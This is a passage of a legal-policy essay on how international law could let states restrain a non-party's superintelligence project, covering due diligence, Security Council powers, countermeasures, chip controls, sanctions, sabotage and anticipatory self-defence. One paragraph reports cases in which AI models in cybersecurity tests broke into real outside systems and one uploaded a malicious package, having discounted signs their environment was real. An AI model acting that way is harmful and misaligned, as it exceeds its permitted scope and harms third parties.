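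The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) applied this duty to the whole climate. It is an advisory opinion, requested by the General Assembly, and does not bind states as a judgment would, but governments and courts give such opinions considerable weight. Under the opinion, a government must act with due diligence, which means taking the measures one could reasonably expect given its resources, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. It must regulate private companies as well as its own agencies, assess the risks of a project, and sometimes warn and consult other countries.

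The judges said that a risk's significance depends on both its probability and its severity. The higher either one is, the more care the state must take. They also adopted a precautionary approach, under which a government may not use incomplete science as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger.

The court held that states have the same customary duties whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. States need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action. A non-party that cooperates as fully as a party may sometimes be treated as meeting its customary duties. One that does not bears "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply. A commentary from the University of Auckland points out that the United States would therefore still have customary climate duties after leaving the Paris Agreement.

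Applied to AI, this reasoning would give a coalition arguments against a state that stayed outside a treaty and acted recklessly. Even a small chance of global catastrophe could require a high standard of care. That state would have to investigate the danger and consult the countries it might affect, even if it had never signed anything. If nearly every other state belonged to the treaty, the treaty's safety rules might also help define the care that outsiders owed.

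Still, the court was interpreting a duty about environmental harm, and extending it to a computer program that escapes control would be a plausible but new step. The court could also rely on decades of reports from the UN's climate panel, and it described the risk to the climate as indisputably established. Scientists disagree far more about ASI. The duty also requires states to take care when they carry out a risky activity, not to avoid it altogether. A country that built a data centre under strict supervision could therefore say it had met its duty. Supporters of a ban, who believe that no existing precaution would be enough, could answer that the only careful course is not to build. That answer depends on the scientific claim in dispute, and the ICJ could not give a binding judgment on the matter unless the holdout had accepted its jurisdiction.

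Events in 2026 showed that AI developers can unintentionally cause harm outside their own systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where people in any country might have downloaded it. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN (August 2026) reported a similar intrusion in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported one involving Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

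A company's mistake is not automatically an act of its government. If one of these intrusions had seriously damaged a foreign hospital, the United States' legal responsibility would have depended on whether its authorities had supervised the company with reasonable care. Before the summer, they might have said that nobody expected an AI model to leave a test and enter a stranger's network. They could hardly say so now, and governments must try to prevent risks they can foresee. The incidents are much weaker evidence about ASI itself, since breaking into a company's computers falls far short of threatening humanity.

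### What the Security Council can impose

The Security Council can create duties for a country that refuses every AI treaty. Almost all states belong to the UN, and under Article 25 of the Charter members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can therefore rely on a holdout's consent to the Charter instead of its consent to an AI agreement.

Before using its Chapter VII powers, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term broadly, to civil wars, terrorism, South Africa's acquisition of arms under apartheid and, in 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A threat need not involve an attack or a breach of law by the country concerned. An uncontrolled AI project could qualify if the Council's members were worried enough about it.

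Resolution 1540 is the closest model for a worldwide AI rule. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after it emerged that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology through a private network. It requires every state to outlaw private efforts to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to secure the relevant materials and control their export. These duties bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT. A similar resolution on AI could require all governments to prohibit private ASI projects, license large clusters and control the sale of chips.

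Resolution 1540 is aimed at terrorists, smugglers and other private actors. It did not oblige India, Israel or Pakistan to give up their nuclear weapons, and a similar resolution on AI would leave a government free to run its own project. This narrow aim helps explain why the vote was unanimous. Even so, India and others complained that the Security Council's fifteen members were making law for the whole world.

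The Security Council can impose a duty on a state under Chapter VII without authorising other states to enforce it by war. During the debate on Resolution 1540, Britain assured other states that the text did not authorise enforcement action on anyone's territory, and that such action would need a new decision. When the Council does authorise force, it usually permits states to use "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", as it did in November 1990 when it gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. A coalition that wanted to bomb a data centre would need a resolution with similar wording, and one that merely condemned the project would not be enough.

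The veto makes such an authorisation hard to get, though a permanent member can let a resolution pass by abstaining. Russia and China did this in 2011, when the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. A permanent member may also vote on enforcement measures against itself, because the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to Chapter VII. Authority to strike a North Korean data centre would require China and Russia not to veto it, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

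If a veto blocks action by the Security Council, the General Assembly can hold an emergency session and recommend measures, as it has done since 1950. Its recommendations can show that most of the world supports a policy, but they do not bind states, and most lawyers doubt that they could make an otherwise illegal attack lawful. One government's ability to block the Council is a real weakness, and it will seem absurd to someone who expects ASI to kill everyone, but it does not transfer the Council's power to the most alarmed states.

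### What other states may do about a breach

If a non-party has clearly broken one of these duties, for example by funding a dangerous project, concealing it from its neighbours and defying a Council resolution, other states may be able to use countermeasures. These are acts, such as suspending a trade agreement, that would normally break an obligation to the offending state but are lawful as a response to its breach.

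The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A countermeasure must aim to bring the offending state back into compliance, not to punish it. It must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Article 50 excludes any threat or use of force that the UN Charter prohibits. A state can take countermeasures only after a breach has happened, not merely because it expects one.

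Of the measures in MIRI's draft, freezing a government's assets could be a lawful countermeasure under these conditions, but bombing its chips could not. Cyber sabotage might or might not qualify. Locking the operators out of a cluster for a week is reversible, but the damage from Stuxnet was not. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed the Stuxnet attack was a use of force.

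Lawyers who want to justify something more drastic sometimes plead necessity, arguing that a state had to break a rule to escape a grave danger. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967 with about 120,000 tons of crude oil. When salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, although it lay outside British territorial waters. Liberia did not protest, and hardly anyone else objected. The bombing resembles a strike on a data centre in that Britain used force to limit a disaster, but the salvors had abandoned the ship, oil was already reaching British beaches, and no foreign government was defending the target. Two years later, states negotiated a convention that gave coastal countries an explicit right to intervene in such accidents on the high seas.

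*On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (Sloane 2012) quotes the conditions for necessity in Article 25 of the 2001 articles. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the world as a whole. A state cannot rely on necessity if it helped to create the danger.

A strike on a data centre would be hard to justify under almost every condition. It would not be the only way to stop the project if sabotage or an interrupted shipment of chips could also stop it. It would damage the target state's interest in its own territory and people. The United States and China might also have helped to create the danger, because their companies developed much of the technology that the holdout was using.

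In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that a distant peril might meet the legal requirement of imminence if its distance made it no less certain to occur. Someone who thinks ASI is almost certain to kill everyone could rely on this reasoning, but not someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent. Hungary lost the argument because the ecological dangers it feared were uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them.

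Article 26 is a more general obstacle, because necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. Some lawyers have suggested that a small, limited operation might be unlawful without amounting to aggression, in which case a state might still be able to plead necessity. An airstrike on a major facility in another country is unlikely to fit that description.

The strongest reply would be that these conditions were not written with human extinction in mind. If a project really were about to kill everyone, hardly any of the host country's interests could outweigh that. International judges have shown some hesitation when survival is at stake. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was in danger. But that question concerned self-defence,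 not a separate right to attack out of necessity.

Sloane doubts that Article 25 reflects customary law. In the 1997 case, the ICJ cited only the Commission's draft when it accepted the plea of necessity as custom, and the Commission then cited the court to support its final text. He also objects that a general plea can give a government "two bites at the apple", because the law of self-defence already requires force to be necessary. If a state that failed that test could try again under Article 25, the test would hardly restrain it. National courts can punish people who abuse a defence of necessity, but no international court can be relied on to hear a dispute over a preventive strike.

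In its first contested case, the ICJ ruled on both a breach and the forcible response to it. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later the British navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible for the deaths because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The court also held unanimously that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. It rejected Britain's claim to a right of intervention, observing that such a right would be reserved for the most powerful states.

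The judges awarded Britain about £844,000, which Albania did not begin to settle until the 1990s. Nobody could expect such a payment to make up for a catastrophe caused by ASI, and the delay shows how little a judgment may achieve against an unwilling state. But the judges treated Albania's breach of duty and the lawfulness of Britain's response as separate questions, which the argument about holdouts tends to merge. Albania had broken its duty, yet Britain still had no right to send in its minesweepers. A non-party that recklessly built ASI could likewise violate custom or a Council resolution without becoming a lawful target. A coalition that wanted to strike would still need the Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

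## Pressure that stops short of an attack

A coalition that wants to stop a project without bombing it can start by offering or refusing trade, and it rarely needs legal permission for this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another country's affairs, because a state need not keep trading with another unless it has agreed to. The embargo did breach a treaty of friendship that the two countries had signed in 1956. The members of an AI agreement would also have to check their own promises, above all the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which restrict import and export bans but make exceptions for health, conservation and essential security interests.

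### The Montreal Protocol's trade rule

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so moving a factory to a state outside the treaty would have defeated the protocol's purpose. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required the parties to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect in 1989. The parties ended exports to non-parties in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other goods that contained CFCs from non-parties.

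The parties gave up on also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that factories used CFCs in making products ranging from electronics to frozen food, often leaving no detectable trace. In 1993 an expert panel concluded that the cost of testing would far outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer.

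Under an exemption in Article 4, parties could go on importing from a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it was fully complying with the protocol's limits and it had supplied the data to show this. A government could therefore refuse to sign and still avoid the penalty by following the limits. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's post on the subject describes no such exemption. Its proposal would deny non-parties AI chips and chip-making equipment whatever they were doing. Adding an exemption would help with countries that dislike the treaty but have no interest in superintelligence.

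South Korea is the clearest case of the trade rule helping to bring a country in. Its CFC production rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient, and it expected the switch to cost much more than the aid on offer. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989 and could not risk losing its American and European customers. It joined in 1992, under the threat of a ban on goods made with CFCs, which would have covered many of those electronics. The parties abandoned that ban as impractical the following year.

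Trade pressure alone did not bring the largest developing countries into the protocol. Few of them apart from Mexico joined before 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. India and China had said they would join only if the money was adequate, and the fund added $80 million for them to its initial $160 million. By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties. The OECD could not separate the effect of the trade rule from the effects of the fund, the ten-year grace period for developing countries and the arrival of cheaper substitutes. It did find that the rule grew stronger with each new member, because a non-party had fewer countries left to trade with. According to Brack, who studied the protocol's trade measures, even the negotiators later disagreed about which of the rule's two aims mattered more.

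The same idea has come up in the negotiations on plastic pollution. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) reviews how such rules could attract members and prevent free riding. For AI, the MIRI team suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters, having richer members pay most of the cost of monitoring, and banning AI services from non-parties. Customs officers would have the same problem as with circuit boards, because a drug designed with a prohibited AI model looks like any other drug. A more serious problem is that manufacturers could replace CFCs, sometimes saving money, but a government that wants superintelligence for the power it might bring has no substitute. The offer should appeal to most countries, which want AI for hospitals and factories, but probably not to the determined holdout that worries MIRI.

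### Withholding chips

A coalition can also try to make a dangerous project impossible by withholding what it needs. AI chips are a good candidate because few companies can make them.

| Step | Main suppliers | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
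| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging of processor and memory | TSMC | Taiwan |

The United States and China could not close this supply chain alone, although Washington claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology. They would also need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, which would complicate any formal role for it. The MIRI team believes that if all of them took part, no outsider could produce state-of-the-art chips. Countries can refuse to export chips to another country without its consent, though this may lead to a trade dispute. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge.

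China's experience suggests that MIRI is right about how hard it would be to catch up. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that China's Huawei will produce chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s this year, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's main bottleneck is memory. If it used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. A smaller country starting from nothing would do far worse.

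Even so, 880,000 H100s would make 880 clusters the size of the hidden one in the earlier example, each able to pass MIRI's training limit in about 12 days. Export controls can keep China behind the United States but not below that limit, so the plan needs China as a member. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China. An agreement between the two would start with roughly four-fifths of that hardware on its members' territory.

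Smugglers can get large numbers of chips past export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper combines an estimate based on chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers with one based on sales on China's grey market. The range is wide because nobody knows how many schemes have escaped notice. Trade records also hint at smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

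That leakage amounts to about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which a government can tolerate if it only wants to slow a competitor. A ban on superintelligence would have to let far fewer chips through. If smugglers diverted one in a thousand of the H100-equivalents Nvidia ships in 2026, they would have enough for 23 clusters of 1,000. MIRI's coalition would have better tools than today's customs officers, because it would track every new chip from the factory and require owners to keep large groups of chips in monitored buildings. It would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold.

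Controlling the chips themselves isn't enough if a customer can rent them from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely, which American rules generally permit. Governments can also reverse a decision to deny chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell China its H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there.

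The MIRI team expects a holdout's existing chips to wear out and become obsolete, but estimates of how soon vary widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives them one to three years, relying partly on an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke doubts that figure, noting that Google has reported eight-year-old chips running at full load, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Meta has better evidence, from recording hardware failures on 16,384 H100s over 54 days of training. TrendForce reports that, at this rate, an operator would lose about 9 per cent of its chips a year. Just over half of a holdout's chips would then still work after seven years, and more if its technicians could repair some.

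Obsolescence would help the coalition even less. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so any old stock soon becomes a small share of the total, but the old chips still run as fast as before. Scher and colleagues similarly explain that inspectors must track down existing chips because the danger depends on how many are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's supply.

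Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation required for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls about sixfold. Anthropic (December 2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. MIRI's limit is a hundredth of that. At the threefold rate, it would take about four years before a developer could match a 10²⁶ model within the limit, and at the sixfold rate about two and a half.

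These rates reflect a field in which thousands of researchers compete and share ideas. MIRI's draft would ban much of that research, and a lone holdout with few chips would probably advance more slowly. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation about sevenfold.

The draft is therefore also meant to withhold expertise. Parties would forbid their citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. A state may punish its own citizens for what they do abroad, but it needs a non-party's consent to arrest them there.

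### Sanctions and North Korea

Sanctions put pressure on a government by cutting off ordinary trade and money as well as dangerous goods. In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. It demanded that North Korea abandon its nuclear weapons and reverse its withdrawal from the NPT. It also barred all states from selling the country heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods.

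The legal basis was strong because the Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so its demands bound North Korea whether or not the withdrawal was valid. The Council demanded that North Korea rejoin the treaty, but it did not authorise an attack if North Korea refused, because the resolution relied on Article 41, which covers only measures other than armed force. Without the Council, each government may still stop its own trade with a non-party, and may freeze that country's state assets if the conditions for countermeasures are met.

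North Korea is a poor example of stopping a state that pursues dangerous technology, though the MIRI team calls it a good example of how countries can deal with one. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests, the last in 2017, and now has dozens of warheads. The Council banned its main exports and capped its fuel imports only in the later years. The export bans cut its official exports by more than four-fifths in 2018, but the government kept its weapons and found other income. UN investigators suspected it of stealing about $3 billion, mostly in cryptocurrency, between 2017 and 2023.

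The sanctions may have slowed the programme or discouraged other countries from copying it, but these effects are hard to measure. A coalition that included China could also do better, since nearly all North Korea's trade goes through China and the sanctions depended heavily on how strictly Beijing applied them. But the harshest sanctions came more than ten years after the first test, and a coalition trying to stop an AI project would have much less time. Seismographs around the world could detect a nuclear test, and the Council responded within days, but no comparable signal would reveal that a training run had produced something dangerous. Sanctions would have to start before anyone had proof that clear if they were to affect an AI project.

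### Interception at sea and in the air

A coalition might try to intercept chips on their way to a non-party. As the British learned with slave ships, a navy generally may not board another country's vessel on the high seas. Ships without a nationality are an exception, which is why Spain could lawfully board the *So San*, the ship taking North Korean missiles to Yemen in December 2002. The ship flew no flag, and its name and nationality markings were obscured (Kerr, *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*). The boarding party found the missiles under bags of cement (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

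The right to board the ship did not include a right to confiscate its cargo. Dawn's *US returning seized Scuds to Yemen* quotes the White House explanation that there was authority to stop and search, but "no clear authority to seize the shipment". Neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which many suppliers restrict missile exports, and the regime is informal in any case. Politics may also have mattered, because Yemen was helping the United States against al-Qaeda and its president had assured Vice President Dick Cheney that the missiles were only for Yemen's defence.

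Almost six months later, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative to organise such seizures, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Nautilus Institute's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* lists possible legal grounds for intercepting North Korean shipments, including self-defence, blockade, a new treaty and a Security Council resolution. The participants chose a more modest approach, promising to use the powers they already had over their own ships, ports and waters, and to ask other governments for consent. More than 100 states now support the initiative.

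States can stop a shipment without force if the ship's owner consents. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to send the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear programme. The seizure probably helped, but Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March.

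Chips are much harder to intercept than missiles. Servers holding 1,000 H100s weigh about 16 tonnes, so a single cargo plane could carry several thousand of the chips. A government may order a suspicious aircraft over its territory to land, but international aviation law forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A plane that flew only over friendly countries and the open sea could be stopped only if its country of registration or one of the countries below it cooperated.

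### Sabotage

Sabotage, unlike a trade ban or a search in a friendly port, takes place inside the non-party. Foreign agents who damage a facility there without permission violate the country's sovereignty. In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace protest ship, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. After a ruling by the UN Secretary-General, France apologised to New Zealand and paid it $7 million.

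Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation below the level of force can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's sovereignty. Britain has maintained since 2018 that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty, and that such an operation is unlawful only if it amounts to prohibited intervention or breaks some other specific rule. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. On their view, a coalition could be in breach even if it only disabled a few servers for a day.

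The British view may not give a coalition much more freedom. The ICJ defines prohibited intervention as coercion on matters that each state may decide for itself, and joining a treaty is normally one of them. A cyberattack meant to force a government into an AI agreement could therefore be unlawful under either view. The coalition would have a better argument if the non-party had broken a Security Council resolution or its duty to prevent harm abroad, because the project would then no longer be entirely for that state to decide.

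Whether sabotage counts as a use of force depends mainly on its effects. Most governments that have stated a position compare the damage with that caused by ordinary weapons. Locking operators out of a cluster for a day would probably not qualify, but ruining thousands of chips might. Some of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed attack as well as a use of force. If they were right, Iran could have claimed a right to armed self-defence. Sabotage intended to avoid a war could therefore give the target state a legal argument for responding with force.

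Sabotage has usually only delayed the programmes it targeted. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but by late 2013 Iran had installed some 19,000. Stuxnet also infected around 100,000 computers, many in other countries. Sabotaging a training run might delay it by weeks or months, provided the developers had not already copied the model elsewhere. Secrecy is also a drawback, because a government that thinks its equipment has merely failed will repair it and carry on.

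### What "last resort" requires

Under MIRI's draft, parties are to try milder measures first but may skip them when time is short. A strict reading of "last resort" requires a party to try every alternative and see it fail before using force, while a looser one requires only good reason to expect the alternatives to fail in the time left. The UN Charter follows the looser reading, since Article 42 allows the Security Council to use force if it considers that other measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate".

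The requirement that force be a last resort is hard to defend if read strictly. The philosopher Michael Walzer observes in *Arguing About War* (2004) that if we took "last resort" literally we could never fight, because there is always something else to try. If a training run will end in a week, a treaty party should not have to spend that week on visa bans that nobody expects to work in time.

But the looser reading depends on a forecast, which the party that wants to strike would make under MIRI's draft, whereas Article 42 leaves that judgement to the Security Council. On 7 March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq, Hans Blix, said his remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies judged that peaceful means had run out and invaded less than two weeks later. The inspectors had found no stockpiles because there were none, and another few months might have made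 that clear.

A workable test would cover the whole period in which the coalition knew of the danger. If the coalition had refused for years to offer the non-party inspections or supervised access to computing, it could not fairly cite the last week as evidence that diplomacy was too slow. The test would also have to apply to measures in combination, since governments can negotiate, freeze assets and intercept shipments at the same time. A measure can be worth trying even if it can't end the project. Briefly disabling the machines in the hidden cluster, for example, might give inspectors enough time to get inside.

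## Self-defence against a danger that is not yet an attack

A government that bombed a data centre abroad without the Security Council's permission would have to claim that it was defending itself. MIRI's draft treaty cites the right of self-defence without arguing for it. A full argument would need four premises:

1. The facility threatens the lives of the striking state's people.
2. That threat is an armed attack, or an imminent one.
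3. Nothing short of force would stop it in time.
4. The force is proportionate to the danger.

If all of these conditions held, Article 51 of the UN Charter would permit the strike whether or not the host country had joined the treaty. Whether the facility threatens people's lives is mainly a scientific question, on which scientists disagree. Lawyers have argued most about whether such a threat can count as an armed attack, especially since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

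### The text of Article 51 and the burning of the *Caroline*

Article 51 calls self-defence an "inherent right", and a state that uses it must report to the Security Council at once. On the strictest reading of the words "if an armed attack occurs", a state must wait until an attack has begun. Iran relied on this reading in a 2025 reply to the United States that the United Nations (2025) circulated. The ICJ has never settled whether a state may respond to an attack that is about to happen. Its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua required an armed attack but left that question open.

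Most governments and lawyers accept that a state may sometimes defend itself before it is attacked. They argue that the word "inherent" in Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves an older customary right, which they usually trace to the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into New York and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. An American died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

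The case is weak authority for a first strike, because the rebels were already fighting Britain when the boat burned. The law professor Marty Lederman points out in *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* (Just Security, 2016) that since 1945 states have almost always waited until an enemy had attacked them at least once before claiming self-defence against its future attacks. A non-party with a data centre would normally have attacked nobody, so a coalition that bombed the data centre would be claiming a right that governments have hardly ever used.

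### Closeness in time, or the last chance to act

On the traditional reading, an attack is imminent when it is about to happen, as when tanks have massed on the border and will cross in the morning. Other lawyers ask whether the threatened state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack would come much later. Lederman finds support for this in Webster's wording, which applies "instant" to the need to act, not to the attack. He quotes the lawyers Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, who argue that a state facing a severe and highly probable threat should not have to let its only opportunity pass because the harm is still far off. They caution that distant threats are harder to predict, and that a state that could still strike next year should try other things first.

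Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, turned this approach into a list of factors in 2012. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at Sheffield, quotes it in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). Under Bethlehem's list, a government should consider how immediate the threat is, how likely an attack is, whether it would continue a pattern of armed activity, how much damage it would do, and whether there is likely to be a later chance to stop it with less harm. The Chatham House Principles, drawn up by a group of lawyers in Britain in 2005, add the risk of misjudging the danger. Tsagourias reports that Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted this broader approach, but concedes that their view may not represent that of the rest of the world. Bethlehem was writing about terrorist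 groups, many of which had attacked before and promised to do so again.

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, notes in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) that most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual* rejected a strict requirement that an attack be about to happen. They preferred the "last feasible window of opportunity", which lets a state act when it would otherwise lose the chance to defend itself effectively. But the manual also requires the attacker to be clearly committed to launching an armed attack.

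This second condition matters a great deal for AI. Suppose the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips will finish its training run tomorrow, and its owners will then copy the model to sites that nobody can find. On the traditional reading, a coalition may not bomb the building today, because no attack is about to happen. On the last-chance reading, the timing is no obstacle, but the coalition would still have to identify the attack it was about to lose the chance to stop, and the people at the cluster may not be planning one.

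### Osirak and the American strategy of 2002

Israel made a last-chance argument to justify its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Its government said that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and that once the reactor was running, an airstrike would spread radiation over Baghdad. The Security Council rejected this claim of self-defence and unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. It considered Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions.

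The United States voted for the resolution. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes its reasoning in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026). The United States said that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a country's military capacity to destroy another was not a sufficient basis for using force against it. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means. A coalition that had spent years negotiating with a holdout could try to argue that Kirkpatrick's objection did not apply to it. It would have no such answer to the broader reasoning, because a data centre that might produce superintelligence is at most a capacity to do harm.

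After the attacks of September 2001, the American government claimed a much broader right of self-defence. President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 called for action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". According to Lederman, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the next month that self-defence could justify war against Iraq even if the probability that Iraq would attack with weapons of mass destruction, or pass them to terrorists, was "relatively low". The office did not require evidence that a window of opportunity was closing.

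On that reasoning, a facility that could do enough harm would be a lawful target almost regardless of how likely that harm was. But when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it told the Security Council that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, and did not rely on self-defence against a future danger. Finucane writes that the American government has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defence. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2002 advice, though the government evidently didn't think the theory would persuade other states.

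### Iran and the argument from imminence

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium. According to *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025), American intelligence reports from the start of the year suggested that Iran could turn its uranium into weapons-grade material within days. The same reports estimated that Iran was at least a year from having a missile warhead and found that it had not decided to build a weapon. The day before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties.

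Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon (2025), forwarded the official justification to the Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. In the justification, the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, called the threat imminent and the operation Israel's "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Tsagourias agreed. He cited Iran's record of attacks, its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction, and the agency director's statement in April that Iran was months away from a weapon. He argued that a country that waited for a nuclear strike might have nothing left to defend itself with.

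The United States joined in on 22 June. It claimed in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel after peaceful measures were exhausted. The American case therefore depended on the Israeli one. Galbraith reports that only Israel clearly supported the American bombing at the Security Council's emergency meeting, while Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied its legality.

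The argument from imminence was weaker when the two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, because the earlier strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Mike Waltz wrote that any analysis of imminence had to take account of Iran's conduct over decades, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Finucane replied in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that old attacks, however terrible, do not give a country a permanent right to strike back. He added that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium, and that the head of the National Counterterrorism Center had resigned, saying Iran posed no imminent threat.

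Several other lawyers reached the same conclusion. In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026), Federica D'Alessandra of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, accepts that the threats from Iran were real and persistent but explains that a threat can exist without being imminent. More than a hundred American-based specialists signed a letter, Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), calling the attack a clear violation of the Charter. Schmitt had been open to the idea that Israel's attack of June 2025 was lawful, but shortly before the war of 2026 he and two colleagues wrote that no similar justification existed. His change of view is significant because he accepts the last-chance reading and still thought the facts did not satisfy it.

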